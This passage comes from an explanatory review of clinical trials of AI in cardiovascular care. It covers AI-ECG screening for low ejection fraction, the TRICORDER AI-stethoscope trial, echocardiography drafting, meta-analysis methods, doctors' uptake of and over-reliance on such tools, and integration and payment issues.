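| Pregnancy trial, 2024 | 1,195 in Nigeria | LVEF below 50% | 4.1% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 2.12 (1.05–4.27) |
| Mortality-alert trial, 2024 | 15,965 in Taiwan | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| ARISE, 2024 | 43,234 in Taiwan | Median time to open a blocked artery | 82 min | 96 min | 14 min shorter |
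| Atrial fibrillation trial, 2025 | 520 in Taiwan | New anticoagulant prescription within 90 days | 23.3% | 12.0% | Hazard ratio 1.85 (1.11–3.07) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 0.83 means patients in the AI group died at a 17% lower rate. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event, which for rare events is almost the same as comparing the percentages. The interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the tool may have had no effect.

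### How alerts led to more diagnoses

In EAGLE, the Mayo Clinic ran its network on routine ECGs from adults without known heart failure. The researchers randomised 120 care teams instead of individual patients (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*). A doctor who gets an alert about one patient may examine the next more closely, and randomising whole teams keeps this from affecting the control group. The network also scored the control group's ECGs, but the doctors in that group did not see the results.

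Among patients flagged by the network, 49.6% of those in the AI group had an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% in the control group. Doctors found a low LVEF in 19.5% of flagged patients in the AI group and 14.5% in the control group. The total number of echocardiograms was similar in the two groups, so doctors were mostly directing scans to different people. Across everyone in the trial, the gain was about one extra diagnosis per 200 patients.

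Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested another model on hospital inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. They randomised individual patients by medical record number, so one doctor could have patients in both groups. The alerts did not lead to more scans, even among flagged patients, but scans in the AI group found more disease. Either doctors in that group were better at selecting patients to scan, or the difference arose by chance. Doctors consulted a cardiologist about 29.3% of flagged patients in the AI group and 23.5% in the control group, which may explain any better selection. The researchers decided to analyse consultations only after seeing the other results, so this explanation still needs a separate test.

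The trial also departed from its registered plan, the public record in which researchers state their methods in advance. The plan was to count patients found to have an LVEF of 35% or less within 90 days, among 84,000 patients at several hospitals. The trial instead counted those found to have an LVEF of 50% or less within 30 days, at one hospital. Tsai and colleagues write that they made the change early in the trial because the higher cut-off suited inpatients better, but they didn't update the registry until October 2024, 17 months after enrolment ended. Researchers who can choose between cut-offs after seeing the data are more likely to find a significant difference by chance. The choice could have mattered in this trial, because the increase was clearest for an LVEF of 31% to 40% and there was no significant difference for an LVEF of 30% or less.

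The Nigerian trial enrolled women at six hospitals who were pregnant or had recently given birth, a period when some women develop a weak heart muscle. It tested two tools together, a digital stethoscope with AI and a 12-lead AI-ECG. The odds ratio of 2.12 in the table is for the stethoscope. For the 12-lead ECG it was 1.75, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 3.62, so the trial does not establish that the ECG model alone increased diagnoses. Every woman in the AI group also had an echocardiogram because the protocol required it, whereas in ordinary care a doctor has to decide whether to order one.

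### What share of flagged patients had the disease?

Ahmed and colleagues give positive predictive values of about 20% for EAGLE and 34% for the Taiwanese inpatient trial. These figures are not comparable, because the 20% is a share of all flagged patients and the 34% only of those who had a scan. The table gives both shares for each trial. The EAGLE counts are approximate because they come from published percentages and the 343 scanned patients that Lin and colleagues report.

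| Group | Flagged | Scanned | New low LVEF | Share of all flagged | Share of those scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, AI group | 692 | 343 | 135 | 19.5% | 39% |
| Inpatient trial, AI group | 629 | 231 | 79 | 12.6% | 34.2% |
| Inpatient trial, control group | 583 | 248 | 50 | 8.6% | 20.2% |

Lin and colleagues give a much higher value for EAGLE, 71.1%. They apparently divided all of the roughly 244 new diagnoses in the AI group by the 343 scans of flagged patients, but many of those diagnoses were in people the network had not flagged.

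The true predictive value lies between the two shares. The share of all flagged patients is too low if some unscanned patients had the disease, and the share of scanned patients is probably too high because doctors tend to scan the patients they suspect most. This selection made a large difference in the inpatient trial, where the same model, at the same cut-off and in the same hospital, had an apparent predictive value of 20.2% in one group and 34.2% in the other.

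### Why two meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. In a meta-analysis of four AI-ECG trials, published in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) found a risk ratio of 1.22 for new diagnoses (interval 0.70 to 2.14), which is consistent with anything from a 30% fall to more than a doubling. Ahmed and colleagues combined three trials and found a clear increase, with a risk ratio of 1.36 (interval 1.12 to 1.64).

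The extra trial in the first analysis is TRICORDER, a British trial of AI stethoscopes that found no increase in recorded heart failure (0.94, 0.86 to 1.02). When Ong and colleagues left it out, their estimate was also 1.36. The two reviews therefore give the same average result for EAGLE, the inpatient trial and the Nigerian trial. They differ in how certain that result is, with Ong and colleagues' interval running from 1.00 to 1.85.

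The difference in width comes mainly from the statistical method. Both reviews calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale:

log of the limits = log(risk ratio) ± m × standard error

Ahmed and colleagues used the standard multiplier of 1.96, which assumes the variation between trials is known, but three trials are too few to measure it well. The Hartung-Knapp method, which Ong and colleagues used, allows for this uncertainty with a multiplier of 4.30 for three trials. Using 4.30 in Ahmed and colleagues' calculation would widen their interval to about 0.89 to 2.07. Ong and colleagues' interval is narrower than that partly because their method also shrinks the standard error when trials agree closely, as these three did.

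With only three trials, the standard method tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow, and the Hartung-Knapp method can give intervals that are too wide. All three trials found an increase, so AI-ECG probably leads to more diagnoses, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

TRICORDER counted new diagnoses among 1.55 million people, while the other three trials followed people who had an ECG or a screening test. Including TRICORDER in the analysis makes sense for a health service that wants to know what happens when it hands out such tools. The other three trials are more informative for a hospital that already records ECGs and wants to add a model.

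TRICORDER may also have influenced the combined result too much. Subtracting the other trials from Ong and colleagues' totals leaves TRICORDER with a risk ratio of about 0.82, well below the 0.94 that the trial reported, apparently because the review used raw counts without the trial's adjustments. The lower ratio made the four trials look even less consistent than they were.

EAGLE needed an adjustment too, because patients of the same care team tend to be treated alike and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. Ahmed and colleagues divided its size by

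1 + (average group size − 1) × similarity within groups = 1 + 502 × 0.0017 = 1.85

and so counted its 22,641 patients as 12,216. They assumed 45 groups, the number of practices, although the trial randomised 120 teams. The error hardly matters, as the combined risk ratio stayed between 1.35 and 1.37 when they tried other corrections.

Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating is easier to defend. They point out in the table's notes that doctors knew which patients had AI results, and that the trials combined different LVEF cut-offs, follow-up times and devices. Ong and colleagues also rate the certainty as low.

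### Deaths, heart attacks and atrial fibrillation

The mortality-alert trial tested a model that uses the ECG to predict death. When a patient in the AI group had a high-risk ECG, the doctor received an alert. Within 90 days, about 288 people in the AI group and 342 in the control group had died, roughly one fewer death for every 140 patients. The trial was not blinded, but this cannot have affected the count, because finding a death, unlike making a diagnosis, does not depend on how hard a doctor looks.

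The result is promising but fragile. The upper limit of the interval for the hazard ratio is 0.99, so a few more deaths in the AI group would have made the difference non-significant. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the AI group and 2.4% of the control group died of heart causes. Few treatments reduce deaths twelvefold, so part of that difference is probably chance. The alert also did not name a disease, so it is unclear what doctors did differently and whether doctors elsewhere would do the same. Lin and colleagues, who include members of the trial team, cite an estimated cost of $59,500 per death prevented, with an interval from a net saving to $385,950. A second trial in another health system would be more useful than any further analysis of this one.

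ARISE tested a model that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The standard treatment is to open the artery with a balloon, and hospitals track the time from arrival to this step, called "door-to-balloon" time. In the AI group, the software alerted the cardiologist on duty directly. Lin and colleagues report that 89.5% of its alerts were correct, compared with 12.9% for the ECG machine's own software, which may be why cardiologists acted on them even at night. ARISE enrolled 43,234 patients, but the 14-minute reduction in door-to-balloon time comes from only the 132 who had this kind of heart attack, 67 in one group and 65 in the other. Other studies have linked faster treatment to lower mortality, but ARISE had too few of these patients to detect a difference in deaths.

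The atrial fibrillation trial measured treatment as well as diagnosis. Atrial fibrillation can cause strokes, and anticoagulants lower that risk by reducing clotting. Among patients flagged by the model, doctors newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 47.8% of the AI group and 36.0% of the control group, and almost twice as many patients started an anticoagulant in the AI group as in the control group. Stroke was not one of the trial's main outcomes.

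The English trial PULsE-AI used health records to identify people at high risk of atrial fibrillation and invited those in the AI group for testing. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of the invited group and 4.93% of the control group, a difference far from statistically significant. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues list the trial as a success, using the 9.41% rate among people who actually took the test. But people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it, for example because they already have palpitations, and the control group includes both people who would have accepted and people who would not. The comparison of 5.63% with 4.93% avoids this bias because it is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as randomised.

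### Trials in echocardiography

In the echocardiography trials, a cardiologist usually corrects an initial assessment made by either software or a person, and the researchers count the corrections. The best known is a 2023 single-centre trial of 3,495 stored echocardiograms from 3,035 patients. Either a model or a sonographer made the initial LVEF assessment, and a cardiologist who did not know which gave the final value. Heo and colleagues report that the cardiologists changed the value by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the model's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The cardiologists could not tell the model's assessments from the sonographers'.

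Fewer corrections do not necessarily mean greater accuracy. A cardiologist who has just read a draft value of 55% may accept it for a ventricle they would have measured at 50% on their own. Because the cardiologists did not know who had made the draft, this tendency should affect both groups about equally. But the draft still influences the final value, so showing which group's drafts were closer to the truth would require a separate measurement, such as CMR.

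AI ECHO INSIGHT, a larger trial of the same kind, tested AI drafts of the whole report. Kaiser Permanente's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* describes three groups, in which cardiologists worked alone, from a sonographer's draft or from an AI draft. The researchers presented the results in November 2026. *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of AI drafts and 49.7% of human ones. This result met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI drafts were not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The cardiologists could not distinguish AI drafts from human ones, according to *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026).

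Cardiologists took an average of 4.6 minutes to finish an AI draft and 8.5 minutes when they started from nothing, without AI. The trial's entry on Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, shows that the researchers had planned this comparison from the start. In many hospitals, however, a sonographer has already prepared a draft. O'Sullivan quotes Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist outside the study, who points out that cardiologists needed 282 seconds with a sonographer's draft and 274 with an AI draft. For these hospitals, AI saves the cardiologist 8 seconds per scan. It might save more of the sonographer's time, which those figures don't include.

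A change to any of 15 items counted as substantial, whether or not it would affect treatment. The overall rate of changes also does not show differences between tasks. Tadwalkar notes that the AI did better on the heart's pumping function but worse on aortic stenosis and on pressures in the right side of the heart. Underestimating aortic stenosis could delay a valve replacement. The AI drafts needed about as many changes as sonographers' drafts but more than cardiologists' drafts.

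A 2026 trial in Japan measured sonographers' time directly. Four sonographers performed 585 screening scans, with AI measurements on some days and without them on others. A scan took 13.0 minutes with AI and 14.3 without, and sonographers recorded 3.4 times as many measurements with AI. They completed 16.7 scans a day with AI and 14.1 without. The shorter scans cannot explain all of the increase in daily scans, because saving 1.3 minutes on each of 14 scans frees only 18 minutes, enough for one or two more. The sonographers knew when they were using AI and may have worked faster on those days.

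AI did less well in PROTEUS, a British trial of stress echocardiography with 2,341 patients. A stress echocardiogram shows how the heart moves under exertion, and doctors use it to decide who needs an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries through a catheter. The trial tested whether doctors who also had an AI reading made these referrals at least as well as doctors without one. It did not demonstrate non-inferiority, meaning that it could not rule out a loss larger than the researchers had agreed to accept. This does not prove that the AI made decisions worse.

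### How good are the trials as a group?

Ong and colleagues' review covers 31 trials of AI in cardiovascular care, including some of phone apps and stroke software. Twenty-two (71%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, though that count includes a trial of stent planning that showed only non-inferiority. The total of 1.69 million patients is also a misleading measure of the amount of evidence, because 92% of them were in one trial, TRICORDER, and the median trial had 455.

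Most trials measured a step in care as their main outcome, such as a test, a diagnosis or the length of a procedure. Only three used a hard clinical outcome. One was the mortality-alert trial. In another, AI guidance made atrial fibrillation less likely to return after ablation, a procedure that destroys the tissue sustaining the abnormal rhythm. In the third, stroke patients at hospitals with AI decision support had fewer new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths within three months (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93).

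That stroke trial also dominates the review's most striking combined result, a 26% reduction in major cardiovascular events with AI that reads medical images. It supplied more than 90% of the patients, and the other two trials tested software for CT scans of the coronary arteries. Leaving out any one of the three trials made the result non-significant. The combined result is therefore weak evidence for AI in heart imaging and no evidence for AI-ECG.

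Ong and colleagues judged only 7 of the 31 trials (23%) to have a low risk of bias. They had some concerns about 15 and rated 9 as high risk. The most common problem was that doctors and patients knew who was in the AI group. This is hard to avoid when the AI issues alerts, but it matters when the outcome is a diagnosis, because a doctor who knows about an alert may record a borderline result differently.

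Many trial reports also leave out what a hospital would need to know before copying the trial. CONSORT-AI, a reporting checklist published in 2020, has 14 items specific to AI. The median trial met 57% of them, and none met all 14. Many reports did not state the version of the algorithm, so a buyer cannot check whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested. Others did not analyse the software's errors or explain which recordings it had to reject.

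### What does an earlier diagnosis prove?

EAGLE counted diagnoses within 90 days, and the inpatient trial counted them within 30. In the control groups, doctors may have diagnosed some of the missed cases a few months later. For those patients, the benefit of AI is an earlier diagnosis, and its value depends on what doctors do with the extra time.

Earlier diagnosis can also make patients appear to live longer. Suppose a woman would learn of her low LVEF in 2028 and die in 2031. If an AI-ECG finds it in 2026 and treatment changes nothing, she lives five years after diagnosis instead of three, but dies on the same day. Researchers call this lead-time bias. A trial avoids it by counting deaths from the day of randomisation, as the mortality-alert trial did.

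Some extra diagnoses may not matter to the patient. The two larger trials counted an LVEF of 50% as low, so measurement error alone could lead to a person with a true LVEF of 52% being diagnosed, prescribed tablets and worried. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the trials cannot rule out this kind of overdiagnosis.

There is still good reason to expect some benefit. Tsai and colleagues cite trials from 1992 in which enalapril and captopril improved outcomes in people with a low LVEF. If AI-ECG finds similar people and doctors prescribe effective drugs, some of them should live longer. Evidence that screening leads to treatment is missing, because the AI-ECG trials reported who started treatment too inconsistently for Ahmed and colleagues to combine the results. An economic analysis of EAGLE estimated that screening costs $27,858 for each extra year of life in full health, but it had to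 assume a health benefit that the trial did not measure.

In the inpatient trial, 4.3% of the AI group and 4.5% of the control group died within 30 days (hazard ratio 1.00). This does not show that earlier diagnosis is ineffective, because the AI group had only about 28 more diagnoses than the control group, and nearly 300 deaths. Even if treatment had saved one in ten of those 28 people within a month, there would have been about three fewer deaths, far too few for the trial to detect.

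A rough calculation shows how large a trial would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in the death rate, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

patients, where p is the usual death rate. Suppose that treating 20 newly diagnosed people prevents one death. With one extra diagnosis per 200 patients, as in EAGLE, screening would prevent one death per 4,000. If 4% of patients die during the trial, each group would need nearly 10 million people.

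Researchers would need fewer patients if they enrolled only those whom the model flags. In EAGLE, alerts led to 5 extra diagnoses per 100 flagged patients, which would prevent one death per 400. If 10% of these sicker patients die during the trial, each group would need about 226,000 people. If everyone flagged in the AI group had a scan, and the scans found a low LVEF in 30% of them, compared with 14.5% under usual care, about 23,500 people per group would be enough. Counting hospital stays for heart failure as well as deaths could reduce the number further. Two more trials of AI-ECG for low LVEF, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had not reported results when Ahmed and colleagues updated their search in September 2026.

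## Why do accurate tools go unused or get misused in daily practice?

A model can help a patient only if someone runs it, reads the result and acts on it. In TRICORDER, the largest trial of AI in heart care, British family doctors received an AI stethoscope, but after a year their practices had found no more heart failure than practices without one. The researchers attribute this to low use, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In the American EAGLE trial, the software ran automatically, and about half of the flagged patients still did not get a scan.

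### What TRICORDER found

The stethoscope records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG while a doctor holds it against the upper left edge of the breastbone for 15 seconds. Three algorithms with regulatory approval then give yes-or-no results for an LVEF of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and heart-valve disease. The review *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that in a study of 2,960 American adults, an AI stethoscope detected an LVEF of 40% or less with an AUROC of 0.85.

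Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 general practices in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. The 96 practices in the AI group, with 701,933 registered patients, received stethoscopes and training, while the other 109, with 851,242 patients, carried on as usual. In the AI group, 972 clinicians made 12,725 examinations with the device. The researchers compared how often new diagnoses of heart failure appeared in the health records of all registered patients, whether or not they had been examined with the device.

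The rate ratio was 0.94 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the true effect could be anything from a 14% fall in diagnoses to a 2% rise. Doctors in the AI group also did not diagnose a larger share of their patients in the community, before they went to hospital in an emergency. Diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either, according to Hinze in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

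The result was much better when the researchers matched patients examined with the device to similar patients in the control practices. Diagnoses of heart failure were 2.33 times as common in the examined patients (interval 1.28 to 4.26), atrial fibrillation 3.45 times and valve disease 1.92 times. The public heard these figures first, because the team presented them at a conference in August 2025, months before the full paper came out. *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), a press release from the manufacturer, Eko Health, also led with them.

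### Did the device double diagnoses in the patients examined?

The researchers think the AI stethoscope may have helped, but that too few doctors used it for the whole practice to benefit. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* quotes Patrik Bächtiger, one of the trial's lead authors, who says the algorithms performed well but doctors needed to be able to use them easily in busy clinics.

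In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley objects that this second comparison is no longer randomised. The researchers randomly assigned the device to practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it. The control patients had all seen a doctor in person at least once, though not necessarily for a stethoscope examination. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records. In a comment on the article, Florian Klinglmueller adds that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease.

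Matching can correct for age and recorded illnesses, but it can't fully correct for the reason a doctor used the stethoscope. Suppose that 4% of patients with new breathlessness are diagnosed with heart failure within a year, compared with 1% of other patients of the same age and history. If 60% of the examined patients are breathless, 2.8% of them will receive the diagnosis. If only 10% of the matched controls are breathless, 1.3% of them will. The rate is then more than twice as high in the examined group, even if the device has no effect.

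The whole-practice result gives a way to check the claim. The 12,725 examinations equal 1.8% of the registered patients in the AI group, assuming that each was of a different person. If the device multiplies the diagnosis rate in these people by k, the rate ratio for the whole group should be

rate ratio = 1 + share examined × relative risk × (k − 1)

Here the relative risk is the examined patients' chance of receiving a diagnosis without the device, divided by that of the average registered patient. The control practices recorded 1,984 new cases, or 2.3 per 1,000 patients. At that rate, the AI practices would have had about 1,636 cases without the device. The table shows what a doubled rate (k = 2) would add.

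| Relative risk of examined patients | Extra diagnoses if their rate doubles | Expected rate ratio for all AI practices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 59 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 297 | 1.18 |

The upper limit of 1.02 allows only about 33 extra diagnoses. That is enough for the diagnosis rate to have doubled among the examined patients if their risk was average, in which case low use could have hidden the benefit. But their risk was probably several times the average, because doctors used the device on people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, while the average registered patient in the AI group was 44 years old. At five times the average risk, the upper limit allows an increase of only about 22% in the examined patients.

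This calculation is rough. Some examinations came late in the year, leaving less time for a diagnosis. If that halved the effect, a doubled rate would still fit for patients at up to 2.2 times the average risk. The practices may also have differed initially in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The device may have brought forward diagnoses that doctors would have made a few months later anyway, a shift that would not appear in a yearly count. The two results are hardest to reconcile if the true ratio was 2.33, but they nearly agree if it was close to 1.28, the bottom of its interval. A ratio of 1.28 would give a rate ratio of 1.025 if the patients were at five times the average risk.

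A better test would randomise whether doctors see the result rather than access to the device. Doctors would examine whichever patients they chose, and the software would show them the result for only a random half. Both groups would then consist of patients a doctor had wanted to examine.

### Why doctors stopped using the stethoscope

Use was low for the number of patients, but higher than the minimum the researchers expected. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) expected at least 60 examinations per practice per year and planned to step in if the average fell below five a month. The actual average was about 133 per practice a year, or 11 a month.

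A few practices account for much of that average. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that five practices made 34% of all recordings and that one of them made nearly a fifth. The other 91 practices averaged about 92 recordings each. By the twelfth month, nearly 40% of practices no longer used the device. The British Heart Foundation, which funded the trial, puts the figure at 70% in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, but that includes practices that still used it occasionally.

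The recording takes 15 seconds, but the doctor also has to install an app on their own phone, log in, pair the phone with the stethoscope and get a clean signal. The stethoscope sends its signal by Bluetooth to the app, which passes it over the internet to the algorithms and displays the result. Pillay adds that doctors then had to type the result into the patient's health record by hand because the two systems were not connected. When the researchers asked what would most increase use, doctors ranked a link to the health record above payment.

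Some of the same researchers had expected the device's familiar shape to prevent this problem. Their 2022 study, *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, got adequate recordings from at least 93% of patients and suggested that upgrading a tool doctors already carry might overcome the poor long-term use of other small ECG devices. The trial protocol was more cautious, warning that doctors might not keep using the stethoscope because the trial did not require them to.

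A smaller study that Hinze describes shows how an AI stethoscope can perform when using it is someone's job. Trained coordinators examined 357 patients aged 50 or over for moderate or severe valve disease. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of 13 cases with audible signs, and an ordinary stethoscope detected 6. The AI stethoscope also raised about 45 false alarms, compared with 15 for the ordinary one. With only 13 cases, these figures are imprecise, and several authors had worked for the manufacturer. Even if the accuracy holds up, a practice would have to pay for the coordinator.

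Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, which he says had nearly complete uptake because its alerts were part of the health record. But in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), doctors report that the alerts reached them by email, outside the record, and that they rarely opened the AI report stored inside it. EAGLE's real advantage was that the software analysed ECGs that staff were already recording, so no doctor had to remember to run it.

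### The work that follows an alert

Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from ten EAGLE care teams: the five that had ordered the recommended echocardiogram most often and the five that had ordered it least often. Both groups raised much the same complaints, so these complaints alone do not explain why some teams acted on the alerts more often than others.

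Doctors received few alerts, but each one created extra work. The network flagged 692 patients in the AI group, roughly a dozen per care team over the whole trial, and one doctor remembered only three. Alerts usually arrived when the patient was not there, so the doctor had to look up the record, phone the patient and explain that a computer had found a possible heart problem. One participant said this added a half-hour call to the day, but that ordering the scan would have taken no time if the alert had come during an appointment. Doctors who neither ordered a scan nor explained why not got reminder emails, and they lost track of which alerts they had dealt with.

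It was also unclear who should act on an alert, because the software sent every one to the patient's primary care doctor, even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG or a cardiologist was already treating the patient. The doctor had to find out whether someone else was handling the problem. A hospital could fix much of this by sending the alert to whoever ordered the ECG and suppressing it for patients with a recent echocardiogram, but the software needs access to the health record to do either.

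Each positive result also requires follow-up tests. The British Heart Foundation reports that two-thirds of the people the TRICORDER stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it, so a practice would investigate about three people for each case found. In Britain, the usual route is a blood test for a hormone that rises in heart failure, followed by an echocardiogram and a specialist appointment if the level is high. Kelshiker and colleagues report in their protocol that only 10% of patients complete this route on time. If the extra patients join the same queue, some people with more urgent symptoms may wait longer.

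EAGLE's doctors had the same worry, and one said an echocardiogram costs several thousand dollars. In the trial, the total number of echocardiograms did not rise significantly. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* says this suggests the tool may be cost-effective. But 349 of the 692 flagged patients did not get an echocardiogram. A hospital that scanned every flagged patient would need about twice as many appointments for this group as the trial used.

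### Ignoring right answers and accepting wrong ones

Doctors can lose the benefit of an accurate tool by ignoring it. One EAGLE participant received alerts for patients already known to have heart disease and began to disregard them after a couple. Those alerts may have been correct, since people with heart disease often have a low LVEF, but the doctor learned nothing new from them and became more likely to miss a useful one.

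It is hard to say how many cases doctors missed by not scanning 349 of the flagged patients. If one in ten of them had a low LVEF, doctors missed about 35 cases, compared with the 135 they found among flagged patients. Counting every ignored alert as a mistake would exaggerate the problem, because some decisions not to scan were sensible. One patient was dying of liver disease, and others needed cancer treatment more urgently.

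The opposite error is over-reliance, or accepting an answer that the doctor would have recognised as wrong without the software. An experiment can measure it by asking doctors to read the same kinds of ECG without AI, with a correct AI answer and with a deliberately wrong one. The average accuracy with AI is then

accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × B

where q is the share of cases the model gets right, A is the doctors' accuracy when it is right and B is their accuracy when it is wrong.

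Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. With AI, they are right in 95% of the cases where the model is right but only 50% of the cases where it is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the doctors' overall accuracy rises to 90.5%, even though they now make far more mistakes on the cases the model gets wrong. If the model's accuracy then falls to 60% on a new ECG machine, the doctors' accuracy falls to 77%, lower than without AI. In this example, AI improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. A hospital that sees an overall benefit could therefore lose it after a change of equipment, even if its doctors use the tool in the same way.

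Over-reliance on computer output is older than deep learning. *Efficient Neural Architectures for Real-Time ECG Interpretation on Limited Hardware* (Mbilinyi, Moller-Hansen et al., 2025) cites a 2006 study of how accurately cardiologists read ECGs when the computer's analysis was incorrect. The blinded echocardiography trials did not measure over-reliance, because they did not compare cardiologists' responses to correct and deliberately wrong drafts. The nearest evidence comes from the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, who sometimes wrongly changed a decision after seeing a saliency map.

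Over-reliance is most dangerous when no later test would reveal the mistake. An echocardiogram corrects a false positive from an AI-ECG, but after a false negative the doctor may do nothing further. The algorithm in the TRICORDER stethoscope is designed to detect an LVEF of 40% or less. Many people with heart failure have a higher one, so a correct negative result can still mislead a doctor who takes it to mean "no heart failure". Klinglmueller puts the device's sensitivity in the trial at between 20% and 40%, though he could not find how the researchers had established who was ill. Even at 40%, the software would miss 60 of every 100 patients with the disease. Anyone with symptoms still needs the blood test in the British guideline, whatever the stethoscope shows.

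### Connections, delay and hardware

For an AI-ECG result to reach a doctor without extra work, the recording has to go from the ECG machine to the hospital's ECG archive and then to the model, and the result has to return to the right patient's record. Each connection needs a shared format. Hodson (2026) describes a commercial platform, MyoVista Insights, that supports the usual formats. HL7v2 is a standard for messages that carry orders and results between hospital systems, and SMART on FHIR lets an outside program open within the health record. In June 2026 the platform added its first outside AI-ECG, which flags an LVEF of 40% or less. A hospital that connects one such platform can add later models without repeating all the work, but it then depends on that supplier.

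The cardiologist David Ouyang, whose group developed the LVEF model EchoNet-Dynamic, thinks the cost of connecting AI tools to hospital systems will drive many products off the market. In *Five claims about echocardiography AI that will be true by 2030* (Ouyang, 2026), he counts about 50 AI algorithms cleared for heart ultrasound in the United States, 30 of which only take measurements. Each needs a link to the image archive, a security review, staff training and a purchasing decision. These cost about as much for a tool that measures one thing as for one that drafts the whole report, but the single measurement is worth much less than a drafted report to a laboratory that already makes that measurement by hand.

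His own experience supports the argument. His group offered EchoNet-Dynamic free to echo laboratories, archive companies and ultrasound manufacturers, and he calls the attempt "a non-starter". The TRICORDER researchers also gave practices their stethoscopes, but nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using them by the twelfth month. In both cases, making the tool free left most of the burden in place, because the hospital or doctor still had to do the work.

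Ouyang predicts that measurement tools will become free features of ultrasound machines by 2030. He also expects AI to spread faster in echocardiography than in radiology. This is partly because most echo reports use a fixed menu of findings that software can fill in, while radiologists mostly write free text. These are one developer's forecasts, but manufacturers have already begun to build such measurements into their machines.

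Computing power is a smaller obstacle for most hospitals. Mbilinyi and colleagues compared five ECG networks on a mid-range gaming graphics card. One was AttiaNet, which has the same design as the Mayo Clinic's network for low LVEF. Another, DeepResidualCNN, won an international ECG contest in 2021. The table gives results for four of the networks on PTB-XL.

| Network | Weights | Time per ECG | Peak memory | AUROC |
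|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttiaNet | 0.15 million | 0.79 ms | 48 MB | 0.99 |
| SimpleNet | 2.59 million | 0.62 ms | 244 MB | 0.99 |
| ParallelCNN | 20.42 million | 0.51 ms | 149 MB | 0.99 |
| DeepResidualCNN | 5.90 million | 1.16 ms | 77 MB | 0.64 |

All four models took about a thousandth of a second per ECG, so a department that records 500 ECGs a day would need less than one second of computing per day. The number of weights is a poor guide to speed, since ParallelCNN has more than 130 times as many weights as AttiaNet and was faster.

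The accuracy figures are less useful. An AUROC of 0.64 for a contest winner suggests that the training settings, which were the same for every network, did not suit it. The study therefore does not show that larger networks read ECGs less accurately. The researchers also combine accuracy and resource use into one "efficiency score":

score = 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − resource cost)

A program that guessed at random and used no resources would score 0.70 on this scale. One of the researchers' own networks scored lower than that on two of the three tasks, so a buyer should check accuracy separately.

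Hardware matters more for a battery-powered device or a clinic with a poor internet connection. TRICORDER excluded practices whose Wi-Fi or mobile signal was too weak, because the algorithms ran on remote servers. At four bytes per weight, a network as small as AttiaNet takes up about 0.6 MB, so it could probably run on a phone. Mbilinyi and colleagues cite a foundation model with 311 million weights as an example of the opposite approach, and it would take up 1.2 GB. The researchers have not yet tested their networks on phones or embedded chips.

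In EAGLE, the delay came between the model's result and the next time the doctor saw the patient, so faster computing would not have helped. A hospital could shorten this delay by running the model as soon as the ECG is recorded and showing the doctor the result before the patient leaves.

### Who pays, and for what?

In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals for some AI analyses. Hodson reports that in 2026 it pays about $136 for an AI-ECG assessment in a hospital outpatient department, under a payment group called APC 5734. The claim comes from HeartSciences, which sells MyoVista Insights. The American College of Radiology's (ACR) summary of the 2026 rules confirms a rate of $135.93 for that group, but its examples are 3D-printed anatomical models rather than AI-ECG. A hospital should check the code for its own AI-ECG product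 with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, before it budgets for this income.

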